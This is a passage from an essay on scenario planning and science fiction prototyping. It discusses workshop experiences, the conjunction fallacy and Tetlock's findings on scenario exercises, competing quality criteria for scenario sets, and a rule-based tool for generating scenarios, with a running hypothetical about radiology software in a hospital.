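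Supporting notes can fix much of this. Johnson's graphic novel on information warfare for the US Army's Cyber Institute includes non-fiction pieces about the facts behind the plot, and AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about advanced AI, came with research supplements. Godet's criticism is therefore fair against a story published on its own, but much weaker against one that takes its world from a scenario set and includes its sources.

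### The Emerge workshop

Burnam-Fink tried the method in 2012 at a workshop Johnson led at Emerge, an event at Arizona State University. His blog post *Science Fiction Prototyping* (2012) is unusually candid about what went wrong. He had already read Johnson's book and thought Johnson was on to something but "hadn't bothered to write it down".

The participants were all academics interested in the future, and they had sat through a full day of talks. Johnson told them to avoid sleek, minimalist futures, which look like prisons, and to fill their imagined homes with clutter. They then pitched ideas to one another in groups of three to five. This part worked fairly well, although some people could not explain a story briefly and others dominated the discussion.

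The writing went worse. The method was supposed to bring storytelling into the group's work, but everyone wrote alone on a laptop except for one group that divided up the work on a comic. Burnam-Fink considers one manuscript page an hour very optimistic, and says that an amateur can need up to a month to get a 3,000-word story into readable form. The workshop allowed one day. By the time the participants presented their stories, they were tired and hungry, and the discussion suffered.

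Burnam-Fink also found that much of the skill was tacit, so people who had it could not set it out as instructions. Johnson could identify the central issue in someone's story within minutes, and nobody else at Emerge came close. Johnson has since told Farsight that prototyping is teachable and repeatable and does not rely on one brilliant person. Emerge is only one workshop, but it suggests that the method does rely heavily on one person's skill. Godet had made much the same complaint about Schwartz.

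Bias is harder to find when a method relies on tacit skill. The eight-step scenario guide that Burnam-Fink used for comparison tells planners to examine their own biases and purposes, as well as nearly every outside force. Johnson's five steps take the writer almost straight to the story. Burnam-Fink feared that authors would confirm what they already wanted to believe, and that the other participants' skill would be the only safeguard. In the hospital example, a writer who liked the software could easily have set the story in a town that had never had a radiologist and now gets results the same day.

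By 2014 he had also objected that the method does not make a group consider alternative futures and gives the group no way to settle a dispute about what would happen next. In the 2015 article he still calls the method promising, but "ultimately problematic" as a way to bring narrative into scenario planning.

Johnson's answer on bias and alternatives is to lay several people's versions of the same prototype over one another. He says that the stories always differ and that he embraces each author's bias. In IEEE's *Brian David Johnson on Futurecasting, Threatcasting, and Building Our Children's Robots*, he describes producing five, 10 or 30 futures and studying them in aggregate. This would catch one writer's peculiarities but not a mistake in the research, because all the futures come from the same inputs. It also adds to the problem of time, since an amateur who takes a month per story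 would need two and a half years to finish 30.

A wide range of futures also makes success hard to judge. In 2020, Johnson worked with epidemiologists on possible effects of the pandemic on the American West Coast. The futures ran from stability to a complete collapse of infrastructure, with no water or power, so almost any outcome would have fallen within that range. When Fast Company's interviewer asked how the futures had compared with what happened, Johnson replied, "It all happened". This cannot be literally true, because the West Coast kept its water and power.

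Burnam-Fink's own solution was a game, Eventuality, in which four players tell a story together in about three hours. In his example, Carol uses nanotechnology to copy Dave's Rembrandt. Alice says that the loss of authentic originals would shock the world economy, and Bob proposes tagging the copies so that originals keep their value. Players support their versions with playing cards, and the best poker hands decide the outcome.

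The game is faster than solitary writing and settles disputes, but a strong hand has nothing to do with whether tagging would work. Burnam-Fink admits that "soap opera" can displace foresight, and he was not sure that the game achieved its aims.

### How the variants differ

Other projects have tried to overcome these weaknesses with more research or more experienced writers. They differ most in how they check that a story is realistic.

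| Variant | Purpose | Who writes | Check on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's prototypes | Show engineers and partners what a product might do to people | Engineers, or authors who have visited the laboratories | Current research |
| Radical Ocean Futures | Explore sudden changes in the oceans and their governance | Scientists, with an artist and a musician | A year-long review of evidence |
| Useful fiction (FICINT) | Prepare military and security leaders for future conflicts | Authors who know defence | References to real technology |
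| French Red Team | Surprise defence planners with threats from 2030 to 2060 | Science-fiction authors and illustrators | Scientific and military advisers |
| Design fiction | Start a debate about how people would live with a technology | Designers | Usually none that is formal |
| Arizona State's anthologies | Explore the social effects of technology for a wide public | Science-fiction authors and researchers | Work with experts |

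Radical Ocean Futures has the most thorough check. *Adventures in Science Fiction Prototyping* (Merrie, Keys and colleagues, 2023) traces the project to Andrew Merrie's anger, as a doctoral student in Stockholm, at companies that exploited gaps in the law of the high seas. He spent a year analysing emerging marine technologies, changes in ecosystems and shifts in policy, drawing on hundreds of papers he had collected for an abandoned study. The project's academic article, *Radical ocean futures-scenario development using science fiction prototyping* (2017), gives the scientific reason for using fiction, which is that ordinary scenario methods rarely include abrupt change or the ways societies and ecosystems alter each other.

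Merrie wrote three stories set between 2050 and 2070. One is the obituary of a fishing magnate, one is partly the log of the last fisherman, and one describes a recovery of the oceans. He and Patrick Keys, an atmospheric scientist, then placed the stories on two axes and filled the one empty quadrant with a fourth, in which rising seas break up society on land and people settle peacefully on the ocean floor. Planners in the Shell tradition start from the matrix, whereas Merrie and Keys used it to check stories that were already written. This check takes little effort and answers the objection about alternatives, but it can reveal only gaps along the chosen axes.

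The two scientists are much less strict about plausibility than about evidence. Merrie wants to end what he calls the "cult of plausibility", in which people dismiss an idea as implausible to protect the status quo. Keys cites the ice shelf that holds back the Thwaites glacier in Antarctica. For years scientists thought of it as something to monitor, but in 2021 researchers warned of major ice loss within several decades.

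The example shows that experts can be slow to accept a real danger. But they changed their minds because they saw the ice changing, and their experience does not help anyone choose among the many ideas that still look implausible. Polina Levontin, a fisheries modeller who took part in the same conversation, adds that national delegations come to fisheries negotiations to secure food, money and jobs, and that it is very hard to get them to consider speculative futures for which there may be no affordable policy.

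Sweden chose the project's artwork for the United Nations ocean conference in 2017, and a Swedish member of the European Parliament used the pictures to start discussions with students. These examples show that the project got attention, but not that it changed how anyone governed the oceans.

In defence, the best-known form is useful fiction, or FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence". The political scientist P. W. Singer and the writer August Cole popularised it with *Ghost Fleet*, their 2015 novel about a war between the United States and China. A sceptical officer can use its hundreds of endnotes to confirm that a weapon exists or is in development, but not that the two governments would behave as they do in the plot, which is usually the more doubtful part.

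The French armed forces ministry took a different approach with its Red Team, set up around 2020. Science-fiction authors and illustrators invented threats, such as a pirate nation of stateless people, with advice from scientists and the military. The advisers could object to errors while the authors could still correct them before publication. However, the ministry kept some scenarios secret, so outsiders cannot judge those on any of Godet's conditions.

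Design fiction has the loosest rules. The science-fiction author Bruce Sterling coined the term in 2005, and designers use it for invented objects, films and documents from a possible future. Kymäläinen's examples include products that track the behaviour of cats and dogs, and a system that enforces the law with drones. Some practitioners say that every project is unique and that nobody could write a definitive guide. Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009) treats it as a virtue that fact and fiction can become "productively indistinguishable". Blurring the two may help people take an unfamiliar object seriously, but it is the opposite of what McBain means by transparency.

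Ed Finn founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University in 2012, the year of the Emerge workshop. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, Finn (2025) recalls that he used to think of films such as *Terminator* as a shorthand that gave a crowd a common reference point before the serious discussion began. He later came to see fiction and research as influencing each other. The centre publishes its stories in free anthologies, several with funding from US federal bodies.

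Anthologies and Red Teams avoid most of the trouble at Emerge because professional authors have the skill and time to write. But they lose part of what Burnam-Fink wanted, since the hospital's managers would learn less from reading about Osei than from having to decide what he does. In 2012 Burnam-Fink asked whether people need to write prototypes or whether reading the right science fiction would be enough, and he had no answer.

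## Does detail inform or mislead? The objection from judgement research

Managers who write the story of Dr Osei, or only read it, may come away thinking that something like it will probably happen. Psychologists who study judgement attribute this to the story's detail. Detail makes a story more convincing, and people tend to judge how likely a story is by how convincing they find it.

### Why a longer story is less likely

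The conjunction rule of probability is P(A and B) ≤ P(A). The chance that A and B both happen cannot exceed the chance that A happens, because every future that contains both also contains A. P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the chance of B if A has happened and is never above 1.

Dr Osei's story and the events leading up to it have about ten steps, from a worsening shortage of radiologists, through the supplier's purchase of its last rival, to Osei's decision never to overrule the software again. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole story is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For the whole story to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

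The ending is more likely than the whole story because it could come about in other ways. For example, radiologists could also lose their skill in a market with several suppliers. A low probability is therefore not a flaw in a story by itself, but it is a mistake to think the whole story is more likely than one of its parts.

### The experiments of 1983

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people make this mistake often. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still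 made the error in a version that used a rating scale.

Doctors did no better in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case descriptions, such as one of a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition and partial paralysis is very unusual. On average across the cases, 91% of the doctors' rankings rated the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

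In the experiments closest to scenario planning, people estimated the probability of several events in 1983. The participants were 245 students, tested in April 1982, and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July. Most of the congress group were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some participants saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome with a possible cause.

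| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

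The forecasters thus gave the invasion and the diplomatic break together more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave the break alone.

Some psychologists object that people in such experiments are following the rules of ordinary conversation. A person who sees both answers about Linda might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". The objection has some force for Linda but much less for the forecasters, because, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group of forecasters saw only one statement. Nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". A better reason for caution is that Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and say that the results do not show how common such errors are. The forecasters' estimates also differed too little to affect many decisions, since few would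 change because a risk rose from 0.14% to 0.47%.

### Why causes persuade

Tversky and Kahneman think much of the error comes from the link between cause and effect. People naturally ask how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion, and their fairly high answer raises their estimate that both will happen. In one test, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. Only 29% made the error when the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, which removed the link.

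This is awkward for the Shell tradition, which requires every scenario to follow a chain of causes. An added motive or cause is most persuasive when it explains the event well, is fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind at once, and a good workshop looks for causes of this kind.

Godet's condition of coherence has a similar side effect. Contradictory details greatly reduce the error, and hardly anyone would make it about a man who is described as bored by music but playing jazz as a hobby. A team that removes every contradiction to rule out impossible futures also removes details that might have put readers on their guard.

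Detail can also make people more careful, depending on how it is presented. In another version of the heart-attack problem, 65% of students made the error of giving a higher percentage for men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When students first had to estimate how many men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. When they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, it fell to 25%, and with both changes it fell to 11%.

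Shell's "three miracles" scenario may have worked in a similar way. Each condition added detail, but the list made a future with enough oil harder to believe because managers could see that all the conditions had to hold at once. A story in which each condition led naturally to the next could easily have the opposite effect.

### Unpacking

A related error arises from unpacking, which means breaking a general event into the particular ways it could happen. Unpacking usually raises the probability that people give the event. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a strong effect of this kind among 196 Stanford students. Each student estimated the percentage of American married couples with exactly as many children as the last digit of the student's telephone number. Even with a $10 prize for each of the three most accurate students, the average estimates for the ten digits added up to 199%,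 when they should have totalled no more than 100%.

Suppose the hospital's managers put the chance of a two-week delay in reporting scans at 5%. Asked separately about possible causes, they might say 4% for a faulty update, 3% for a cyberattack, 2% for the supplier's bankruptcy and 5% for a strike, or about 14% in total. At least one of these answers is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which. The managers may have forgotten about strikes when they said 5%, or each danger may have seemed more likely once someone had named it. Unpacking can therefore make an estimate more or less accurate.

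Detail is most likely to help when planners list the ways a plan could fail. Tversky and Kahneman note that a plan succeeds through a series of likely steps but can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 40% chance of failing. Planners can overlook this risk because each step seems likely to work and any particular failure seems far-fetched. Listing the possible failures therefore probably makes their estimates more accurate.

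### Tetlock's scenario exercises

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether scenario exercises improve experts' forecasts. Econlib (2006) summarises the results. Tetlock had political experts imagine a wide range of futures for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, they rated every outcome as more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate as well as less consistent.

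Tetlock argues that experts start with a vague idea, such as all the ways Canada could fall apart, and then imagine specific events: Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, and Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. Because these images are vivid, it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

The exercises did most harm to the people who usually forecast best. Tetlock divides experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. Foxes generally forecast better, but foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors after the exercise. The blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories, and that their accuracy stayed the same while foxes' accuracy fell. Tetlock and Lebow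 (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found similar resistance in judgements about the past, where experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly taken another course.

LeCompte, who reviewed Tetlock's book chapter by chapter for an investment site, adds that the effect grew with the amount of detail. It was also stronger for experts than for people working outside their own field, and stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. When experts saw that their figures were inconsistent, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise.

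Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% does not solve the problem. Suppose an expert first gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up, and after the exercise gives 80% and 78%. Dividing both figures by 1.58 makes them consistent again, at about 51% and 49%, but the chance of a break-up is still more than twice the original estimate. SMIC's adjustment of contradictory answers could therefore leave much of this error in place.

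Two exercises are limited evidence. Canada did not break up, and any exercise that makes experts expect more change will look bad when little changes. The same exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988 might well have improved their forecasts. LeCompte also describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. But Tetlock found that experts generally overestimated the probability of change even without scenarios, so an exercise that raises their estimates further will usually make their forecasts worse. Scenarios did help to correct hindsight: experts tend to remember their past forecasts as better than they were, and scenarios about what could have happened made their memories somewhat more accurate.

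### Refusing to forecast

Planners in the Shell tradition can reply that scenarios are not forecasts, which is one reason they refuse to assign probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman partly agree. They think scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability. The story of Dr Osei led the hospital group to ask whether idle radiologists lose their skill, which is worth asking even if the story has almost no chance of coming true.

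The reply fails when managers use a story to decide where to spend money. If they pay to keep radiologists in practice and leave another danger uncovered, they have judged the first danger to be more urgent. If they did so because of Osei, the warning that the story was not a forecast did not protect them. A scenario set offers some protection that a single story does not, because managers can ask how a strategy performs in each future without deciding which future is most likely.

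Refusing to assign probabilities also does not keep bias out of the workshop. Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, gave volunteers more or less threatening versions of short texts about organisations such as a zoo and a confectionery company. Even the smallest changes in information could bias how they thought about the future. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, observed groups of MBA students building scenarios by the standard workshop method and found that mental shortcuts and biases significantly affected the results. Bradfield considers an experienced facilitator who understands these effects crucial. The students were working for an imaginary client, whereas real managers know their business better. But the doctors' results suggest that this knowledge probably would not protect them.

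The group must also judge which stories are plausible, and people easily mistake a well-told story for a plausible one. Bradfield quotes Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who wrote in 1967 that real history often looks implausible in advance, and that "a man who knew no history might not believe any" of it. A group that keeps only the stories that seem plausible could easily discard the one that happens.

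### Using one bias against another

A more ambitious defence is that the bias is useful. People are often overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow for uncertain quantities. A manager who is 90% sure that demand for scans will grow by 2% to 4% a year may be treating 7% growth as impossible merely because nobody has described such a future. If a vivid scenario makes that future seem more likely than it is, the manager may end up with a more realistic range.

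Schoemaker (1993) made this case with four experiments. Two examined how scenarios affected the ranges people gave, and two whether people's beliefs were consistent. Schoemaker concluded that the psychological benefit of scenario planning seems to come from using one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence.

This need not conflict with Tetlock's results, because the tasks differ. A manager can widen a range without breaking any rule of probability, but an expert who raises the probability of every outcome must break one. Both effects could come from taking neglected futures more seriously.

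The two biases cancel out only if they are about the same size, and a planner cannot measure either during a workshop. The method also depends on how plausible people find the scenarios. If the manager considers 7% growth absurd, the scenario will not change the range. If the manager finds it too believable, the range may shift upwards instead of widening, and lose its low end. The reactions of Tetlock's experts suggest that many people will respond in one of these ways. Hedgehogs, who most needed to doubt themselves, dismissed the scenarios, and foxes took them too seriously.

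A single vivid story is especially risky here because it shifts the forecast in only one direction. A manager who reads about a boom in scanning may raise the forecast and be as confident in the new figure as in the old one. To widen the range at both ends, the hospital would need at least one more story, in which a blood test replaces many scans.

### Whether contrasting stories cancel out

Contrasting stories might also offset each other's exaggerations. If every scenario seems twice as likely as it should, the scenarios are still ranked correctly, and comparing strategies across the set may do managers no harm. This works only if all the scenarios are exaggerated equally. Tetlock's experts considered many contrasting futures, but their probabilities still added up to 158%, and scenarios of change gained more probability than scenarios of continuity.

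To limit this effect, a planning team can write the future in which little changes with as much care as the dramatic ones, although it is harder to make interesting. The team can also give every story about the same length and number of characters. Three bare tables and one moving story about Dr Osei would be worse than four tables, because readers would remember only the story.

It also seems to help if people have to keep their probabilities consistent when thinking about scenarios. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project gave volunteer forecasters less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. *Better forecasting*, a set of online course notes, reports that the scenario training covered driving forces, assumptions, and best and worst cases, but also taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. According to the notes,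 the project's training was a rare exception to the finding that teaching people about their biases seldom improves their decisions. It is less clear how much the scenarios contributed, because the training combined them with the 100% rule, which Tetlock's earlier experts had broken.

### Probabilities for outcomes instead of stories

The most practical answer is to tell the story but assign the probability to a broader event. The hospital needs to know the chance that software will be allowed to sign reports by 2036, however that comes about, rather than the chance that Dr Osei's patient has a collapsed lung. Under the conjunction rule, the broader event is at least as probable as any story that includes it, so a group that gives the story a higher figure can see its mistake.

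Scoblic and Tetlock made a similar proposal in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports that they think scenarios give too broad a view of the future and forecasts too narrow a one. They suggest writing scenarios first and then forecasting "meaningful signposts", which are much like the early signs that scenario planners already choose to watch. For the hospital, a signpost might be whether a regulator licenses unsupervised software for chest X-rays before the end of 2028. Planners can check forecasts about this within a few years, unlike a description of the mood in a small-town radiology department in 2038.

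People can also score broad questions over much longer periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, revisited forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about whether national borders and countries' nuclear status would change. Some of the questions had no final answer until 2022. According to the preprint, *Long range subjective probability*, they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Medical software changes much faster than borders do, so the hospital cannot expect the same accuracy. The results also depended on how history had turned out. The experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had obtained the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

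With this solution, the stories in a scenario set can be detailed without affecting the estimate, provided that the group makes the estimate first. The order matters even more for a single story, because readers who have already read about Osei giving in to the software will find it hard to estimate how often doctors in general would do the same.

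## Which criteria make a scenario set good, and can anyone check them?

A group that keeps its stories apart from its estimates still has to decide which stories are good enough to use. Godet's five conditions are one of several rival lists of criteria. Many of the same terms appear across these lists, but they often refer to different things: a single scenario, the whole set, or the exercise that produced it.

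### What the lists cover

Planners in the Shell tradition often use criteria that Ian Wilson published in 1998. As *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) summarises them, each scenario should be plausible, consistent and relevant to the decision, and should challenge what the organisation expects. The set should also be differentiated, meaning that its scenarios differ in structure and are not variations on one base case.

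Kosow proposes two criteria, traceability and consistency, and divides each into four. *Can a Foresight Exercise be Evaluated?*, from the French foresight centre Futuribles, has one list of criteria for conjectures about the future and another for the exercise itself. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) present a method designed for crisis management. Its criteria, which include creativity, come from earlier foresight research.

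| List | One scenario | The set | The process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godet | Relevance, coherence, likelihood, importance, transparency | – | – |
| Shell tradition | Plausibility, consistency, relevance, challenge | Differentiation | – |
| Kosow | Internal consistency, traceable assumptions | Consistency across the set | Traceable choices of what went into each scenario and into the set |
| Futuribles | Reasoned, rated for probability or uncertainty, precise enough to be refuted | – | A client, clear aims, no foregone conclusion, a time-frame, agreed roles, enough resources |
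| Curnin and colleagues | Criteria from earlier research, creativity | – | – |

Requiring scenarios to differ from one another fills a gap in Godet's list, since four near-identical scenarios could meet all his conditions. Futuribles' requirement of precision is more surprising, because planners who say that scenarios are not forecasts might see no reason to make them refutable. A scenario that describes only what could happen isn't refuted if it doesn't happen, but the hypotheses in it can still turn out right or wrong. A hospital can check whether "software signs half of all chest X-ray reports by 2036", but not whether "software transforms radiology". Precise wording takes only a little more care, and it gives the hospital signs to watch for.

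Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller (2015), in *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research*, explain why the process needs its own criteria. They compare the results of a foresight exercise to a map, and distinguish a well-organised mapping process from a good map, since a careful group can still draw a bad one. People who use the map but didn't help make it can judge the process only from what its makers wrote down.

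Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, rated the process and content of 213 scenarios from the first six months of the pandemic. The process criteria were who took part, whether decision-makers from the affected communities were involved, what information the group used, and whether it later revised the scenarios. The content criteria included the number of scenarios, their complexity and whether they had implications for action. Most of the reported processes were rated towards the low end, and much of the content was generic. Wright had already criticised such scenarios in an article with Cairns, so the study partly tested his own complaint. The ratings measure good practice as the two researchers see it, and do not show whether the better scenarios helped anyone more.

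### What outsiders can trace

Kosow treats traceability as a substitute for taking part in a scenario exercise. People who were not involved need to know enough to decide whether to use a scenario. They should be able to trace which developments the group considered, how it thought those developments affected one another, how it put each scenario together, and why it chose this set over others.

The four levels of consistency matter most when a project combines stories with a computer model. Each scenario must be consistent internally and with the rest of the set. The story must also match the numbers in the model, and the storytellers and modellers must share the same understanding of how things work. If a story has a city's population growing quickly while the model assumes slow growth, the combination will mislead even if the story and the model are each internally consistent.

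Kosow applied the criteria to two projects that combined cross-impact balances with simulation. One was for Germany's environment agency, and the other concerned Lima's water supply up to 2040. The traceability scores, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), draw on 32 interviews:

| What a reader should be able to trace | Environment agency | Lima |
|---|---|---|
| Which developments the group considered | 5 | 5 |
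| How they affect one another | 2 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for experts inside the project | 2 and 6 |
| How each scenario came together | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 |
| Why the project chose this set | 3, for experts only | 1, for experts inside the project only |

These scores count against the formal methods, whose advocates recommend them for being open to inspection. Only people who already understood the method could follow the reasoning, and even the modellers who worked on the same projects had trouble with parts of the cross-impact analysis. In Lima, the team also abandoned the analysis for one of the four scenarios, to keep the support of the group that had helped to write them. Godet wants scenarios to be both coherent and adopted, but here the team had to give up some coherence to get adoption.

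The scores are Kosow's own and come from only two cases. Most of the people interviewed did not think much about traceability or consistency. They may have judged the scenarios by more practical standards that neither criterion covers, such as whether they could use them at work.

### How people have rated scenarios

Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022), in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, tested a technique from intelligence analysis. They trained participants to use it, then asked what might happen in the six months after a Turkish ban on the entry of Syrian refugees. Participants wrote three scenarios on average, typically a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The researchers rated the scenarios on completeness, relevance, plausibility, coherence and transparency. These criteria are close to Godet's, with completeness in place of importance. Önkal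 and Dhami (2025), in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, applied the same five to a simpler method.

The scenarios in the 2022 study did best on coherence. If coherence is the easiest condition to meet, it is a poor way to tell good scenarios from mediocre ones. The scenarios people wrote first were more often relevant and transparent than later ones, whatever their type. A group that always starts with the baseline will therefore probably write a weaker worst-case scenario. An easy remedy is to have different members start with different scenarios.

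A rating is not much use if it depends on who gives it. Curnin and colleagues therefore tested their method's inter-rater reliability, which is how closely people agree when they score the same scenarios independently, with academics and practitioners. They rightly did this before using the method on their own research data. But reliable scores can still be wrong, because raters who have learned from the same literature could easily agree in praising a scenario that no crisis manager would find useful.

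Plausibility may be especially hard to rate reliably. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, found that people judge a scenario's plausibility differently depending on the method used to produce it. They may therefore rate the same future differently when it is described in a story than when it is described in a table of scores.

### Where the criteria conflict

A scenario has to be plausible enough for managers to take it seriously and surprising enough to change their minds. Planners in the Shell tradition expect plausibility to allow for both, because it should cover more futures than probability does. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this with 264 graduates whom they recruited online. The participants studied diagrams of the causes behind British house prices and deaths from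 COVID-19, and saw a current figure for each. They then gave a high and a low future value that would be "surprising", "plausible" or "probable", depending on their group. For house prices, the average gap between the high and the low value was:

| Word in the question | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 |

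"Surprising" produced the widest ranges for both subjects. "Plausible" produced slightly wider ranges than "probable" for house prices, but no reliable difference for deaths. So asking a group for plausible scenarios may produce little beyond what its members think probable. The participants were non-experts who worked alone for about 20 minutes, and discussion could well widen their thinking. A wider range is also not always better, since anyone can widen a range just by raising the top figure.

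The more complete a scenario set is, the harder it is to read. The hospital's seven clusters gave 128 combinations, too many for a manager to read as stories. The full record of reasoning that Kosow wants would add pages to each one. The usual compromise, a short story with a long appendix, works only if someone reads the appendix.

The conflict between consistency and surprise is harder to resolve. A consistency check uses influences the group already knows about, but surprises often come from one that nobody listed. Kuusi and colleagues would call a future possible only if a chain of causes connects it to present evidence, even if that evidence is only a weak signal. Otherwise, they would call it an "abstract possibility". This rule excludes fantasies, but also real dangers of which there is no sign yet.

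Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, suggest defining quality criteria according to the scenarios' purpose. Plausibility matters most when scenarios are used to test a budget, while those meant to unsettle a complacent board need to challenge its assumptions. Some planners prefer to calculate a balance between criteria. *Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios* describes three measures for doing so, including consistency and differentiability, and their use in a mechanical engineering company over eight workshops and three rounds of revision. The calculation shows how much consistency a more varied set would lose, but the directors still have to decide whether to accept that loss.

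### Two careful raters and three scenarios

Suppose a consultant gives the hospital group three scenarios for 2040:

- **Little changes.** Software remains a useful aid, several companies sell it, and doctors keep the last word on diagnosis.
- **One supplier.** The law lets software sign reports from 2031. By 2036 one company has the whole market and has doubled its fees.
- **The recall.** Software signs reports from 2031, but every product has learned from the same archive of scans and misses the same rare cancer. The regulator withdraws all the licences in 2034. Several companies still sell software as an aid, but a doctor must sign again, and results are seriously late for some time.

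The finance director and the head of radiology each rate the scenarios without consulting the other. Their answers appear in that order:

| | Little changes | One supplier | The recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |
| Consistent | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Relevant | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Challenging | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / Yes |
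| Refutable | No / No | Yes / Yes | Yes / No |

They agree on 11 of 15 judgements, or 73%, only slightly more than the 68% expected by chance. Each of them said yes 12 times out of 15, and two people who said yes at random 80% of the time would agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, divides the agreement above chance by the most agreement above chance that was possible, which gives (0.733 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.17. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

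The finance director doubts that a regulator would withdraw every product at once, and a lawyer could advise on that. The head of radiology objects that "seriously late for some time" is too vague to check, which the consultant can fix by adding a number. Neither rater has been careless, but no further information will settle their disagreement about challenge, because each is challenged by the future they don't expect. That future is one in which little changes for the finance director, who expects software to take over, and a software takeover for the head of radiology, who doesn't.

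They would probably also disagree about the set. "Little changes" and "The recall" both end with a doctor signing reports and several companies selling software, so the finance director might call them the same future. The head of radiology would reply that "The recall" needs spare doctors at short notice. Neither rater can tell from the three texts whether the consultant talked to any patients.

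### Turning the criteria into rules

A computer program at least applies a rule the same way every time. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, applies the Shell tradition's five criteria to sequences of events. An analyst first writes a model of the subject that includes the facts that can change, the events that can change them, the conditions each event requires, and what each actor wants. The program then searches all sequences up to a maximum length and rejects any that break a rule.

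Their worked example is a simplified version of the 1972 oil problem. War may break out in the Middle East, the United States may resupply its ally, and the oil producers' cartel may impose an embargo if it is still united. Alternatively, the cartel may split, which allows the importer's economy to grow. The rules are:

| Criterion | Rule | In the oil example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Facts that exclude each other never hold together | No embargo remains in force after the cartel splits |
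| Relevance | Something the organisation cares about ends up different | The importer's ability to buy oil has changed |
| Challenge | The key questions do not all end as the organisation expects | The future is not a united cartel in a peaceful region |
| Plausibility | Every action serves its actor, answers another action or prepares one that does; events connect; nobody goes in circles | The cartel wants the embargo, and the war leads to the resupply |
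| Differentiation | The set has one scenario for each combination of final answers | Two routes to a divided cartel and a war count as one |

With at most three events, the model allows 14 sequences, including one with no events. Only two pass. One is war, then resupply, then embargo, and the other is a split followed by growth.

The rules are clear, but each is narrower than the criterion it replaces. The challenge rule rejects any future that ends as the organisation expects, so the set can never include the scenario in which little changes, which is one protection against expecting too much change. Suppose the hospital's key questions are who signs and how many suppliers there are, and the group expects a doctor to sign and several suppliers to survive. The program would then also reject "The recall", because it ends with those same answers, although it may be the most dangerous of the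 three scenarios. The analyst could keep it by adding a question about withdrawn licences, but would have to think of a recall first.

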